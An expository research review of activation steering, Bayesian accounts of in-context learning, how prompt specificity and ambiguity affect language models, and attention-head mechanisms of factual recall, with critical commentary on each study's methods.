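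Steering adds m · d to the residual stream at a chosen layer. The number m sets the strength, and a negative m pushes the model away from the behaviour. In the toy memory for "bank", if river texts averaged (1.6, 0.4) and money texts averaged (0.4, 1.6), d would be (1.2, −1.2). A strength of 0.5 would then give a shift of (0.6, −0.6), the same shift that the muddy path produced.

The recipe leaves several choices open. For example, the source text can be a prompt, an answer or both, and the activation can come from the last token or from an average over all tokens (*Where Steering Signals Come From*, 2026). These choices affect the result. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared seven ways of writing the training prompts for the same behaviour. The resulting vectors worked about equally well but pointed in different directions, so it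 is risky to treat any one of them as the model's own direction for a concept.

### One equation for examples and steering

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, proposed that examples and steering change the same quantity. They call it the model's belief in a concept, meaning only a probability. Bayes' rule becomes an addition when one writes probabilities as log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p):

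log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

In their model, examples add to the last term and steering changes the prior:

log-odds = b + a · m + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the starting belief, m is the steering strength, and N is the number of examples. The numbers a and γ set how much steering and examples count, respectively.

The steering term follows from assuming that each concept has its own direction d, nearly at right angles to the others, and that the log-odds of a concept depend on the dot product of the activation with that direction. Adding m · d to the activation then changes the log-odds by m times the squared length of d, whatever the input. Real directions are less independent. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering for sadness also changed the model's belief in anger.

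If every example were equally strong evidence, the log-odds would rise in proportion to N. Earlier measurements had shown that the gains shrink as examples accumulate, following a power law, so Bigelow and colleagues raised N to the power 1 − α to match. This correction is based on those measurements and does not follow from Bayes' rule.

The experiments used yes/no questions of the form "Is the following statement something you would say?" The context contained 0 to 128 earlier questions, all answered as a certain persona would. The main tests used five personas that models rarely adopt by default, such as a narcissist or someone who believes life has no meaning. For each combination of persona, number of examples and steering strength, the researchers averaged the probability of the persona's answer over 100 random sequences. The main model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and they repeated the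 tests on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct.

They then fitted the four numbers a, b, γ and α separately for each persona and model. To test the fit, they withheld the data for about three neighbouring steering strengths at a time and predicted it from the rest. The correlation between the predictions and the model's actual probabilities was 0.98 for Llama, and 0.98 and 0.97 for the other two models. It was also 0.98 for Llama-3.1-70B, though that model adopted the personas after only a few examples. The correlation was 0.87 for more ordinary personas, such as someone interested in science or music. It was 0.96 for a task that took many more examples, in which the model had to label the sentiment of financial sentences with the usual labels swapped around.

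These numbers are impressive for an equation with four parameters, but the test was fairly easy. The equation had been fitted to data with the same numbers of examples at nearby steering strengths, so it mostly had to interpolate. Much of the data also lies on long plateaus near a probability of 1. Predicting where the model starts to favour the persona's answer is harder, and the correlations there were 0.97 for Llama, 0.91 for Qwen and 0.97 for Gemma.

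### Why behaviour can shift suddenly

Suppose b is −4, γ is 0.8 and α is 0.5. Without steering, the log-odds are −4 + 0.8√N. The last column adds steering that raises the log-odds by 1.6.

| Examples | Log-odds | Probability | Probability with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.0 | 2% | 8% |
| 9 | −1.6 | 17% | 50% |
| 25 | 0 | 50% | 83% |
| 64 | 2.4 | 92% | 98% |

Steering moves the midpoint from 25 examples to 9. The same push adds 33 percentage points at 9 or 25 examples but only 6 or 7 at 0 or 64, so someone who tried the vector without any examples would conclude that it hardly works. The general formula for the midpoint is

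N* = [−(b + a · m) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

With α at 0.5, the number of examples needed to reach the midpoint grows with the square of the starting deficit. Halving the deficit from 4 to 2 reduces that number from 25 to about 6.

The log-odds rise smoothly throughout, so behaviour can shift suddenly without a sudden change inside the model. How sudden the shift looks depends on the coefficients. If b were −8 and γ were 1.6, the midpoint would still be 25 examples, but the probability would rise from 4% at 9 examples to 99% at 64.

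*In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) proposed a different explanation, in which a model searches among discrete concepts and can jump from one to another. Bigelow and colleagues can't rule this out with their data, because they fitted averages over 100 sequences. If the model jumped at a different point in each sequence, the average would still be a smooth curve.

### Does a good fit show inference?

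The equation could hold in a model that represents no concepts. With two possible answers, the log-odds are the difference between their scores. If a steering vector changes that difference by a fixed amount and each example changes it by a little less than the one before, the result is the same curve.

Copying is one candidate for such a process. Simply repeating the most common recent answer would fail on these questions, because the persona answers "yes" to half of the statements and "no" to the rest. But attention heads might well succeed by finding an earlier statement similar to the current one and copying its answer. This is a realistic alternative, since Olsson and colleagues found heads that match by similarity.

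Stricter tests look for properties that any Bayesian predictor must have. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested for the martingale property. If a model gives heads a 60% probability, its prediction after one more toss, averaged over that toss's possible outcomes using the model's own probabilities, should still be 60%. They found violations, and the models' uncertainty did not shrink with more data as Bayes' rule requires. They concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

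Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accepted that models are not exactly Bayesian and asked how much this costs. The order of coin tosses should not affect a prediction about the coin, yet it does in language models. After 256 tosses, however, the predictions of Qwen2.5-7B were only 0.020 bits worse than the Bayesian ones, and those of the 14B version 0.011 bits worse. (These figures come from predictions with a small safety margin against extreme probabilities.)

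By that point, the observed frequency of heads gives almost the same answer as Bayes' rule, so the small loss is weak evidence for either. Short sequences are more informative, and there the models were closer to the Bayesian prediction than to the observed frequency, which assigns zero probability to any outcome that has not occurred yet.

### How firmly a model holds a belief

Two observers can make the same prediction from very different amounts of evidence. One has seen 1 head in 2 tosses, the other 20 heads in 40, and both give heads a 50% probability. After one more head, an ideal observer with no initial preference would raise that probability to 60% in the first case and 51% in the second. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) used this difference to measure the weight of a model's belief, defined as the number of new tosses the belief is worth.

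In one experiment, nine models with 8 to 397 billion parameters received either a list of tosses or a summary of the counts, followed by new tosses. An ideal observer would give 64 earlier tosses the weight of 64 tosses in either form. The models gave them the weight of 20 to 53 tosses when they were listed and 9 to 151 when they were summarized, depending on the model and the question's wording. Larger models came no closer to 64.

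Li and colleagues also tested beliefs that came from steering. They added a steering vector once, at the end of a list of tosses, which changed the model's prediction as much as a different list would have. After sixteen new tosses, at most 12% of that change remained in Llama-3.1-8B and at most 24% in Qwen3-8B, compared with 42% and 43% when the beliefs came from real tosses. A neutral passage of the same length, about a town library, left the steered prediction in place, so the new evidence reversed the change rather than the extra text.

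When Li and colleagues kept the vector on at every position, it acted as a constant offset that evidence did not remove, which agrees with the equation from Bigelow and colleagues. That equation does not cover a vector added only once. Results also varied by model. In Qwen3.8-27B, a vector added at 16 positions kept 40% of its effect, compared with 29% for real tosses. This may be because three of every four layers in that model use a running summary of earlier text instead of attention over it, but the study had no other model of this type to compare.

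Li and colleagues think that these models don't keep a running count of their evidence but estimate it again from the text each time they answer. A steering vector that is added once provides no text to reread. To test their idea, they hid the first 48 of 64 tosses from all later positions in Llama-3.1-8B. The activations of the last 16 tosses already reflected the hidden ones, but the model still lost about two-thirds of both the prediction and its weight. This suggests that the "belief" of an attention-based model depends on repeatedly reading the context. That is closer to the view that models mix recent text than the Bayesian vocabulary suggests.

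When some of the larger models reasoned in writing before answering, they wrote down the counts, and 64 tosses were then worth 58 to 67 in either form. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) reports a similar improvement with more complicated evidence. In one task, a model receives the results of simulated experiments on an invented protein and has to say how likely each of eight protein classes is. Without written reasoning, the models' final probability for the right class was at least 30 percentage points lower than that of an exact Bayesian calculation. With reasoning, recent models came close to the exact answer on the simpler version of the task. They worked through Bayes' rule in the text, so the result gives little evidence about what happens in a single pass through the layers.

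### Whether steering imitates context

If examples and steering change the same belief, they might also change the activations in similar ways. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested this in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, using prompts whose examples had shuffled answers, such as English words paired with the wrong Spanish translations. They added a steering vector built from correct prompts and checked whether it restored the right answer.

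It often did, but the vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the typical difference between the activations for correct and shuffled prompts in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. Vectors scaled down to that typical size had very little effect. Replacing the activation at that one layer with the one from a correct prompt had less than 2% of the effect of replacing it at every remaining layer. So in these two cases, context worked through changes spread over many layers, while steering made one very large change at a single layer. Shih and colleagues picked tasks and layers where steering was strong, so the ratios may differ elsewhere.

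Bigelow and colleagues have a smaller result that supports the same conclusion. When they recomputed the steering vector for one persona with examples already in the context, its direction changed abruptly after the first example. Their equation assumes a fixed concept direction, so the vector's direction should have stayed roughly the same.

### Steering and prompting in longer answers

A single token decides the outcome of a yes/no question, but *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) studied longer answers. It compared the activations for the same response with and without an instruction in the prompt. The instruction changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token. Heyman and Vandeputte therefore trained steering vectors to imitate the prompt's effect, including versions whose strength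 varies from token to token.

The table shows how strongly the answers expressed three traits, including sycophancy, as scored by another language model on a scale of 0 to 100. Heyman and Vandeputte adjusted the steering strength so that steered answers were as coherent as prompted ones.

| Model | Prompt | Difference of means, one layer | Trained, fixed strength, all layers | Trained, varying strength, all layers |
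|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 91.5 | 28.9 | 95.8 | 92.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.7 | 30.2 | 91.3 | 96.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.6 | 34.8 | 83.6 | 83.9 |

The usual steering method does far worse than a prompt, but trained vectors applied in every layer do about as well as a prompt or better. Varying the steering strength helped considerably when the vectors acted in only one layer, but made little difference when they acted in all layers.

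Steering was less successful with formatting instructions. Gemma 2 9B followed them 86% of the time with a prompt and 72% with the best steering method. With both together it reached 93%, so the effects of prompting and steering can add up outside yes/no questions too.

How well steering works compared with prompting also depends on what the behaviour requires. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) compared difference-of-means steering with prompting for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. Steering scored 90.8 on personality traits, against 87.9 for prompting. On character types such as pirates it scored 67.1 against 88.7, and on public figures such as Marie Curie 51.4 against 89.1. Bas and Novak suggest that steering can strengthen a tendency but struggles to bring in specific knowledge. A prompt that contains the name "Marie Curie" lets later layers look up facts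 about her, which an average difference between activations may not do. Steered answers were also less relevant to the question, with an average relevance score of 44.0, compared with about 80 for prompting.

### Layers, strengths and inputs

Steering usually works in only a few layers. Bigelow and colleagues found one best layer in each of their three main models but no clear effect in phi-4-mini-instruct. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found no linearly accessible trace of its test concepts in layers 0 to 15 of Gemma-2-2B, then a sharp rise in linear accessibility between layers 18 and 24.

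Steering strength also has to be chosen carefully. According to the log-odds equation, a large enough m should make the persona's answer certain. In practice, the probability of that answer fell back toward 50% at high strengths, even with many examples in the context. Bigelow and colleagues therefore limit their claims to the range where the effect grows steadily. In the longer answers that Bas and Novak studied, trait expression also rose and then fell as strength increased, while coherence declined throughout.

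A steering vector that works on average can still fail on particular inputs. Braun examined 36 sets of yes/no questions on which earlier work had found that steering sometimes has the opposite of the intended effect. Steering was more reliable when the individual differences being averaged pointed in similar directions, and when examples with and without the behaviour were well separated along the vector. Bas and Novak found no relation between separation and success, but they measured separation as the raw distance between the averages, while Braun's index also accounts for how widely the examples scatter around them.

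Features from sparse autoencoders have similar problems. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) reports that steering Llama 3.1 8B with such features worked best in the middle layers. Steering early layers tended to produce chaotic text, and steering late layers had little influence. The study relies on individual examples. In one, a layer 29 feature that an automatic system had labelled "references to coffee" also responded to the word "coffin". When the feature was suppressed, the model continued a sentence about a funeral with "casket" instead of "coffin".

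## Controlled comparisons of vague and specific wording

Steering acts on a model's activations directly, but most users can change only the prompt, and the usual advice is to be specific. To test what specificity does, a researcher needs pairs of prompts that ask for the same thing and differ only in specificity. Such pairs are hard to write because adding detail also makes the prompt longer, brings in new words and may change the question.

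### Ambiguity and underspecification

An ambiguous expression has several separate meanings. "Bat" can mean an animal or a club. An underspecified expression has one general meaning that leaves details open. "Fruit", for example, covers both mangoes and papayas. Questions can be underspecified too. The answer to "Who was the president in 1989?" depends on the country.

To predict the next words well, a model has to work out which meaning of an ambiguous word like "bat" is intended, because text about the animal continues differently from text about the club. It may not need to work out which fruit the word "fruit" refers to, since a text can discuss fruit for pages without that mattering. In the associative-memory picture, an ambiguous word resembles a query balanced between two distant patterns, while a general word resembles a blend of similar ones.

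### Removing detail from a prompt

*DETAIL Matters* (Kim, 2025) tested how a prompt's level of detail affects accuracy. GPT-4 wrote 30 reasoning problems with answers, six in each of five categories, and then rewrote each problem at two lower levels of detail. The most detailed versions averaged 124 tokens and the vaguest averaged 57. GPT-3.5 judged whether each response matched the original answer.

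With no special prompting strategy, GPT-4 got 60% right on the vague versions, 70% on the moderate ones and 83% on the detailed ones. The figures for o3-mini were 34%, 51% and 68%. (Kim describes o3-mini as an optimised version of GPT-3.5. It is a separate reasoning model that normally beats GPT-4 at mathematics, so the comparison between the two models deserves little weight.) The benefit of detail varied greatly by category:

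| Category | Vague | Moderate | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical problems | 45% | 69% | 92% |
| Logic puzzles | 50% | 66% | 86% |
| Code understanding | 48% | 62% | 77% |
| Commonsense inference | 71% | 75% | 79% |
| Decision-making | 52% | 55% | 54% |

These differences may have little to do with wording. Kim instructed GPT-4 to keep the core question but remove "guidance and constraints", and in a mathematical problem a constraint is often a premise. For example, if a problem says that a pen costs £2 and asks what seven pens cost, a rewritten version that omits the price can't be solved, and a model that sensibly asks for the price gets no credit. Kim did not check the rewritten prompts by hand. Missing premises would also produce the pattern in the table, since losing a number ruins a mathematical problem but does little harm to a question about everyday life.

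However, part of the accuracy lost with vague prompts seems to come from how the model uses them, and not only from the premises they leave out. Sampling five lines of reasoning from GPT-4 for each vague prompt and taking the majority answer raised its accuracy from 60% to 75%. The prompts were the same, so they must have contained enough information for GPT-4 to work out, or at least guess, the extra correct answers. With 30 problems, the gap of 23 percentage points between vague and detailed prompts amounts to about seven problems, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

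Kim also used perplexity as a measure of specificity. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal per token:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(tokenₜ | earlier tokens))

Here T is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 20 means a scoring model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Average perplexity was 45.7 for the detailed prompts, 30.3 for the moderate ones and 18.9 for the vague ones. Kim takes this as confirmation that the rewriting worked.

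Perplexity measures how predictable the wording is, not how many readings it leaves open. "What is the chemical symbol for the element mercury?" uses very predictable words and can't be about the planet or the god. "Prithee, what be Mercury's mark?" is much less predictable, but it could be about the element, the planet or the god. A random jumble of words would have higher perplexity than either question. A more direct measure of specificity would be the number of different answers that well-informed people accept as correct for each version.

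### Swapping in more specific words

Another approach keeps a prompt's structure and replaces individual words. Schreiter (2024) did this in the master's thesis *Prompt Engineering*, using questions from the standard tests MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), GPQA (very difficult science questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). The replacements came from WordNet, a lexical database that arranges nouns and verbs from general to specific. A word's specificity score depends on its depth in that hierarchy, the number of more specific words below it and the number of senses it has. In one example, changing "dog" to "poodle" raises a prompt's average noun score from 19.36 to 20.60.

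For each question, Schreiter replaced 33%, 67% or 100% of the replaceable nouns with alternatives of low, intermediate or high specificity, which gave nine variants plus the original. Schreiter did the same separately for verbs, then correlated average specificity with accuracy across the ten conditions for each of four models on each test.

Only five of the 24 correlations were statistically significant, and all five were negative, meaning that more specific wording went with lower accuracy. Three were for verbs in the mathematics problems, in Llama-3.1-70B (−0.89), Mistral Large 2 (−0.87) and Flan-T5-XL (−0.78). The other two were for verbs on MMLU in Llama (−0.79) and nouns on GPQA in Granite-13B (−0.68). About one of the 24 would be expected to be significant by chance, but the Llama and Mistral results on mathematics are strong enough to remain significant after correcting for the number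 of tests.

Schreiter's results do not show that models find specific verbs difficult. The "synonyms" include words that are more general or more specific than the original in WordNet, and replacing "poodle" with "dog" changes the question. In a check on 50 words, the model that identified each word's sense was right only 79% of the time. In a mathematics problem, verbs such as "buys", "shares" and "loses" indicate whether to add, divide or subtract, so a poor replacement can change the correct answer.

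The results for nouns suggest the same explanation. When Schreiter grouped the results by category instead of computing correlations, replacing nouns lowered accuracy more than replacing verbs. The largest drop, 0.154 for Mistral Large 2, came from replacing all the nouns with less specific ones. If accuracy falls whether the new words are more or less specific, the replacement itself is a more likely cause than specificity.

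Schreiter also reports a range of specificity in which models perform best, but this range is based on the number of correct answers at each level, not the proportion. The count could peak at one level simply because most of the questions are there.

The studies by Kim and Schreiter are compatible because they changed different things. Kim's detailed prompts contained information that the vague ones lacked, while Schreiter made the nouns in exam questions more specific. A well-written exam question already determines its answer, so a more specific noun can't rule out any more wrong answers and can only introduce errors. On this interpretation, information that excludes wrong answers helps, and specific vocabulary helps only when it carries such information.

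### Answering without noticing the gap

When a question has several correct answers, a model can ask what the user means, list the possibilities or pick one without comment. *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) studies this choice in instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, using pairs of vague and clearer questions from two existing datasets. In AmbigQA, "Who won MVP at the All-Star game 2018?" is paired with a version that names the NBA. In SituatedQA, the vague versions leave out a time or a place. Zhang and colleagues call all the vague questions ambiguous, but the problem in most of them is a missing detail.

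The models often assumed one meaning of a vague question without saying so. For example, when asked who has won the most men's world cups, Mistral answered that Brazil has won the most FIFA World Cups, although other sports have world cups too. Prompting the models to look for ambiguity helped little. When they could either answer or ask a clarifying question, the three models distinguished vague questions from clear ones with 50% to 55% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. With labelled examples in the prompt, accuracy was between 48% and 60%. These are small models from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are weak evidence of how often current models fail in this way.

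Zhang and colleagues also tested a method that uses the model's uncertainty to detect ambiguous questions. The model rewrites a question with more detail, and the method classifies the original as ambiguous if the entropy of the model's predictions falls by more than 0.5. This would work well if added detail made the model much more certain about vague questions but had little effect on clear ones. The accuracy was only 54% to 62%, which is weak evidence that detail doesn't always narrow a model's predictions, since the method also fails if the model can't tell which detail is missing.

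### Invented words with known meanings

Natural words are hard to use for studying activations because they differ in how many meanings they have, how similar those meanings are, and how often each one occurs. In *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026) avoided this problem by inventing words and training small models on text that contained them. They used one collection of cooking recipes and one of simple children's stories.

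Regneri and colleagues made ambiguous words by replacing two words with very dissimilar vectors, such as "structure" and "marmalade", with one invented word, "structalade". They made general category words in the same way from two very similar words, so "mango" and "papaya" became "papango". Each modified version of the text contained between 1 and 50 invented words of one kind, which replaced either all or half of the occurrences of the original words. With two collections of text, this produced 48 modified versions, plus the two unmodified ones. They trained a six-layer GPT-2 from scratch three times on each version, so any difference between the models had to come from the text or from chance variation between runs.

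When the invented words replaced the originals completely, the models became slightly better at predicting the next token. Regneri and colleagues could predict most of this improvement from the ratio of distinct tokens to total tokens, so the models mainly benefited from a less varied vocabulary. When the invented words replaced only half of the originals, overall accuracy did not change significantly.

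However, the two kinds of word affected nearby text differently. Accuracy was lower in batches of text that contained an ambiguous invented word than in batches without invented words or their originals. Category words caused no such loss, and when they completely replaced the originals, the batches that contained them had higher accuracy. Keeping the originals in the text lowered accuracy for both kinds, and batches with only the originals did worse than those with the invented words. When "structalade" appears half the time and "marmalade" the other half, the model has to divide its probability between two names for the same thing.

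The activation test used the four models with 50 invented words and half of the originals left in place. It compared three kinds of sentence:

- a neutral one, "This is another structalade, like the other one"
- a clarified one, "This is another structalade, like the other marmalade"
- a reference, "This is another marmalade, like the other one"

There were five such sentence patterns. For each, Regneri and colleagues recorded the activation at the end of the sentence after every layer. They then asked whether the clarifying word moved the activation closer to the reference, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles:

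shift = ½ [(cos(x₁, y₁) − cos(x₀, y₁)) + (cos(x₂, y₂) − cos(x₀, y₂))]

Here x₀ is the activation for the neutral sentence, x₁ and x₂ are the activations for the sentences clarified with each original word, and y₁ and y₂ are the references. For example, if "marmalade" raises the similarity to its reference from 0.60 to 0.70, and "structure" raises the similarity to its reference from 0.50 to 0.56, the shift is 0.08.

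The clarifying word shifted the activations for ambiguous words toward the intended meaning, mostly in the middle layers, but hardly moved the activations for category words. For example, adding "papaya" to a sentence about a papango did not bring its activations closer to those for a sentence about a papaya.

Without a clarifying word, the activation for an ambiguous word was closer to the reference for whichever original was more common in the training text. The Bayesian account would predict this for a vague prompt, where the prior determines the reading. It also suggests how a model might settle on one reading without any sign of a choice, since the more common meaning has an advantage before the context adds any information.

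### Does added detail always narrow a representation?

A detail in a prompt does not necessarily narrow the model's representation of the thing it describes, and the category words may be an example. Recipes use mangoes and papayas in much the same way, so a model trained to predict the next word gains little from resolving a general "papango" representation into one or the other. If a later word does depend on the difference, an attention head can copy "papaya" from earlier in the context. The activation at a given position can therefore stay general even when the prompt is grounded.

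Regneri and colleagues acknowledge that the category word and its members may instead have been too similar for the test to detect a change. If the neutral papango sentence already has a similarity of 0.97 to the papaya reference, that similarity can rise by at most 0.03. It would be better to measure what share of the remaining distance the clarifying word closes, or whether it moves the activation more toward the papaya reference than toward the mango one.

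Some of the category words also combine opposites, such as dry and wet, summer and winter, or expensive and cheap, because word vectors place words that appear in similar sentences close together. A word that means "either expensive or cheap" isn't a general term like "fruit", and learning which one applies completely changes the meaning of the sentence. If the activations did not shift even for these pairs, the test probably missed something, but the published averages do not separate them from pairs like mango and papaya.

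The positive result for ambiguous words also needs careful interpretation. In the clarified sentence, "marmalade" comes after "structalade", and attention reaches only backwards, so the activation at "structalade" can't have changed. The shift at the end of the sentence might come from the model inferring what "structalade" meant. It might also come from an attention head copying "marmalade" into the final position, which would make the sentence more similar to other sentences about marmalade. Putting the clue before the invented word and measuring the activation at that word would separate the two explanations.

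The invented ambiguous words were also more ambiguous than natural ones by one measure, how far apart a word's 20 nearest neighbours are in vector space. In the recipes, the average was 0.36 for the invented ambiguous words, 0.28 for natural words with unrelated meanings and 0.29 for the invented category words. By this measure, the natural ambiguous words were closer to the category words, which did not shift, than to the invented ambiguous words, which did. Regneri and colleagues' models distinguish two kinds of vagueness, but it is unclear whether they would treat an ordinary word like "bat" as they treat the invented ambiguous words or as they treat the category words.

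### Sparse autoencoder features and word senses

*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* examines a related question about natural words in trained models. Its test has 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word, half with the same sense and half with different senses. For example, one pair uses "space" for where astronauts walk and for a gap between someone's teeth. For each sentence, the test finds the sparse-autoencoder feature most active at the shared word. The two sentences should have the same top feature if the word has the same sense in both, and different ones otherwise.

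The table shows how often the strongest feature differed between the two sentences. The percentages are approximate because they are derived from the published accuracy and recall.

| Model | Differs when the sense is the same | Differs when the senses differ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 6% | 38% | 0.66 |
| Pythia 70M | 28% | 30% | 0.51 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26% | 30% | 0.52 |

Chance accuracy is 0.5. In GPT-2 Small, the strongest feature was about six times as likely to change when the word's sense changed, but most pairs with different senses still shared their strongest feature. In Pythia and Gemma, the strongest feature was almost unrelated to the word's sense.

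Pythia and Gemma may still separate word senses. The strongest feature may represent something other than meaning, while weaker features represent the sense. When "ball" meant a formal dance, the strongest feature in GPT-2 Small raised the score of "oons", as in "balloons". When "ball" meant one that rolled into a pocket, the strongest feature raised the scores of "handler" and "player". The Pythia and Gemma autoencoders may also suit this test poorly, since the GPT-2 results depended on the number of features and the training settings.

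The reported advantage of later layers and of attention output is also less clear than it seems, because both results rest on how often the strongest feature differs when the word's senses differ. Features that activated at random would score almost 100% on this measure, since they would nearly always differ, whatever the senses. Attention output did worse than the rest of the layer on a combined score that also penalises different features for the same sense. Its features seem to vary more with context in general, and only part of that variation reflects the word's meaning.

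### Neurons that signal a vague question

Besides word senses, a model might also represent whether a question is vague. Zhang and colleagues looked for this signal in individual neurons, meaning single numbers in the activation vector. For each question, they averaged the layer 14 activations over all tokens, and they trained a probe on these averages to separate vague questions from clear ones. They then trained a new probe on only the neurons that most influenced the first.

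Probes could tell the two kinds of question apart using only one neuron each in Mistral and Gemma, and three in Llama. These probes were right 88.6% to 96.9% of the time, compared with 90.7% to 97.1% for probes that used all the neurons. The same neurons worked for both datasets. The models' own responses had separated the two kinds of question hardly better than chance, so the activations appear to contain information that the models do not use when they answer.

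The signal may simply reflect question length, however. The clear questions are mostly the vague ones with words added, and Zhang and colleagues report no control for length. The signal was also strong very early, before layer 5 in all three models and by layer 2 in Gemma. A question's length is available from the start, whereas recognising that "Who was the president in 1989?" needs a country takes some knowledge of the world.

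A single neuron's average activation can reflect the length of a question. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that in many models, a few neurons take enormous values at the first token and sometimes at a few others, and that these values stay nearly constant whatever the text is about. If such a neuron has a value of 300 at the first token and about zero elsewhere, its average is 30 over a 10-token question and about 23 over a 13-token question, even though the neuron did the same thing both times.

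In Mistral 7B, Sun and colleagues found these massive activations at neuron 2070, the same neuron that Zhang and colleagues identified as the signal of ambiguity. Zhang and colleagues used a later version of the model, but Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, found massive activations in that generation too, as well as in Gemma 7B. When they fixed the massive values in Mistral at their averages, the model predicted text just as well as before, so those values are unlikely to store whether a question is vague.

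Length alone might not separate the questions as well as the probes did, because a clear question can be shorter than a vague one. But in Mistral 7B, massive activations also appear at punctuation marks and at words such as "of" and "from", which a clarification may add. This explanation is an inference from separate studies, and the match covers only one of the three models. Lengthening the vague questions with uninformative words would test it, by showing whether the probe starts to classify them as clear.

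### Linking activations to answers

Zhang and colleagues also tried to change the models' behaviour through these neurons. They selected 500 vague questions from each dataset that a model had answered directly, and added a steering vector to the model's activations. The model declined to answer or asked for clarification in 12% to 52% of cases when they changed only the one to three neurons they had identified, and in 54% to 93% when they changed the whole activation. Reversing the change in the selected neurons made models answer 17% to 56% of the questions they had previously not answered directly.

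This is the only result in these studies that uses an intervention to link activations to answers, and it is hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues built the steering vector by comparing vague questions that the model had declined to answer with clear questions, so the vector combines vagueness with refusal. Some of the steered responses look like plain refusals. For example, Gemma named the prime minister of Iraq before steering, but afterward replied that it had no access to real-time information. The scoring counted such replies as successes, although they do not mention a second reading of the question.

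Changing a neuron with massive activations may also disturb the model in ways unrelated to vagueness. Owen and colleagues found that setting these values to zero in Mistral raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from about 5 to about 26 million. Zhang and colleagues still got coherent answers after a different change, but they did not compare that change with an equally large one to unrelated neurons.

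In the other studies, any link between activations and answers is an inference. Kim and Schreiter measured answers but not activations. Regneri and colleagues measured prediction accuracy and activations in the same models but on different texts, and they did not test whether the shift in the middle layers affected the models' predictions. Because of the architecture, wording can affect answers only through the activations, but this does not show whether a specific prompt works by narrowing the representation of a word, by adding text to copy from or by some other change.

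Activation patching could help settle this. A researcher could run a model on "Who was the president of France in 1989?" and on the same question without "of France". Both questions end with the same words, so the researcher could replace the activation at the question mark in the vague version with the one from the specific version, one layer at a time. If the answer changes to François Mitterrand after a replacement, the information about France had reached the final position by that layer. If it changes only when later positions can attend to the word "France", the model was still relying on the text. A control question with an equally long but irrelevant phrase in place of "of France" would show how much of the effect comes from length.

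## Experiments on attention heads: context against stored facts

Many intervention experiments use prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which a single stored fact (Apple) completes. These experiments show which positions and layers the answer depends on. When a false statement added to the prompt contradicts the stored fact, the same methods can show how the model produces one answer rather than the other.

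### How a model recalls a fact

A prompt of this kind has a subject ("Beats Music"), a relation ("is owned by") and a last position, where the model predicts the answer. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced how information moves among these three in the largest GPT-2 and in GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly.

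Their main tool was attention knockout, which stops the last position from attending to chosen tokens over several neighbouring layers. Blocking the subject in the middle to upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words reduced it by 35% to 45%, and this effect came from earlier layers. Geva and colleagues concluded that recall has three steps:

1. Early feed-forward layers add information about the subject to the vector at its last token. In the upper layers, almost half of the 50 words that this vector favoured most were related to the subject. For "Iron Man" they included Marvel, Stark and armor. Cancelling the output of the early feed-forward layers cut this share by about 88%.
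2. The last position takes in information about the relation.
3. Attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to extract the right attribute from the subject's vector.

The model reads "Beats Music" before "is owned by", so it has to retrieve many facts about the company before the prompt specifies which one is needed. The relation then shapes the effective query at the last position. In 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts, the final answer ranked first among all tokens in the output of at least one attention layer. The same token ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so the heads did not just pass on the subject's most prominent word. The remaining third of the prompts showed no such extraction by attention.

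*Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) examines individual attention heads, mainly in Pythia-2.8b, and finds that their separate contributions add up to produce the answer. Given the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", some heads attend to the subject and raise the scores of related words such as Italy and Rome. Others attend to the relation and raise the scores of many countries. Some heads do both, and feed-forward layers at the last position also raise the scores of countries in general. Suppose the subject heads add 3 to Italy and Rome, and the relation heads add 2 to Italy, Spain and France. Italy then has the highest total, 5, although either group alone would leave it tied with other words.

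Some subject heads extract the same attribute whatever the relation in the prompt. After "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one such head still raises the score of "basketball". Changing the relation can therefore change the answer without changing what these heads retrieve, because it changes the other contributions that are added up to give each token's score.

Context can also determine which fact about a subject a model recalls, as the date does in "Who was the president in 1989?". *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) reports that this happens by two routes in four open-weight models. In one, the date changes the subject's vector, and attention heads then read the answer from that vector. In the other, the last position attends to the date directly, and feed-forward layers turn it into a preference for the answer that fits the year.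 The models use both routes on most prompts, and the routes' contributions add up.
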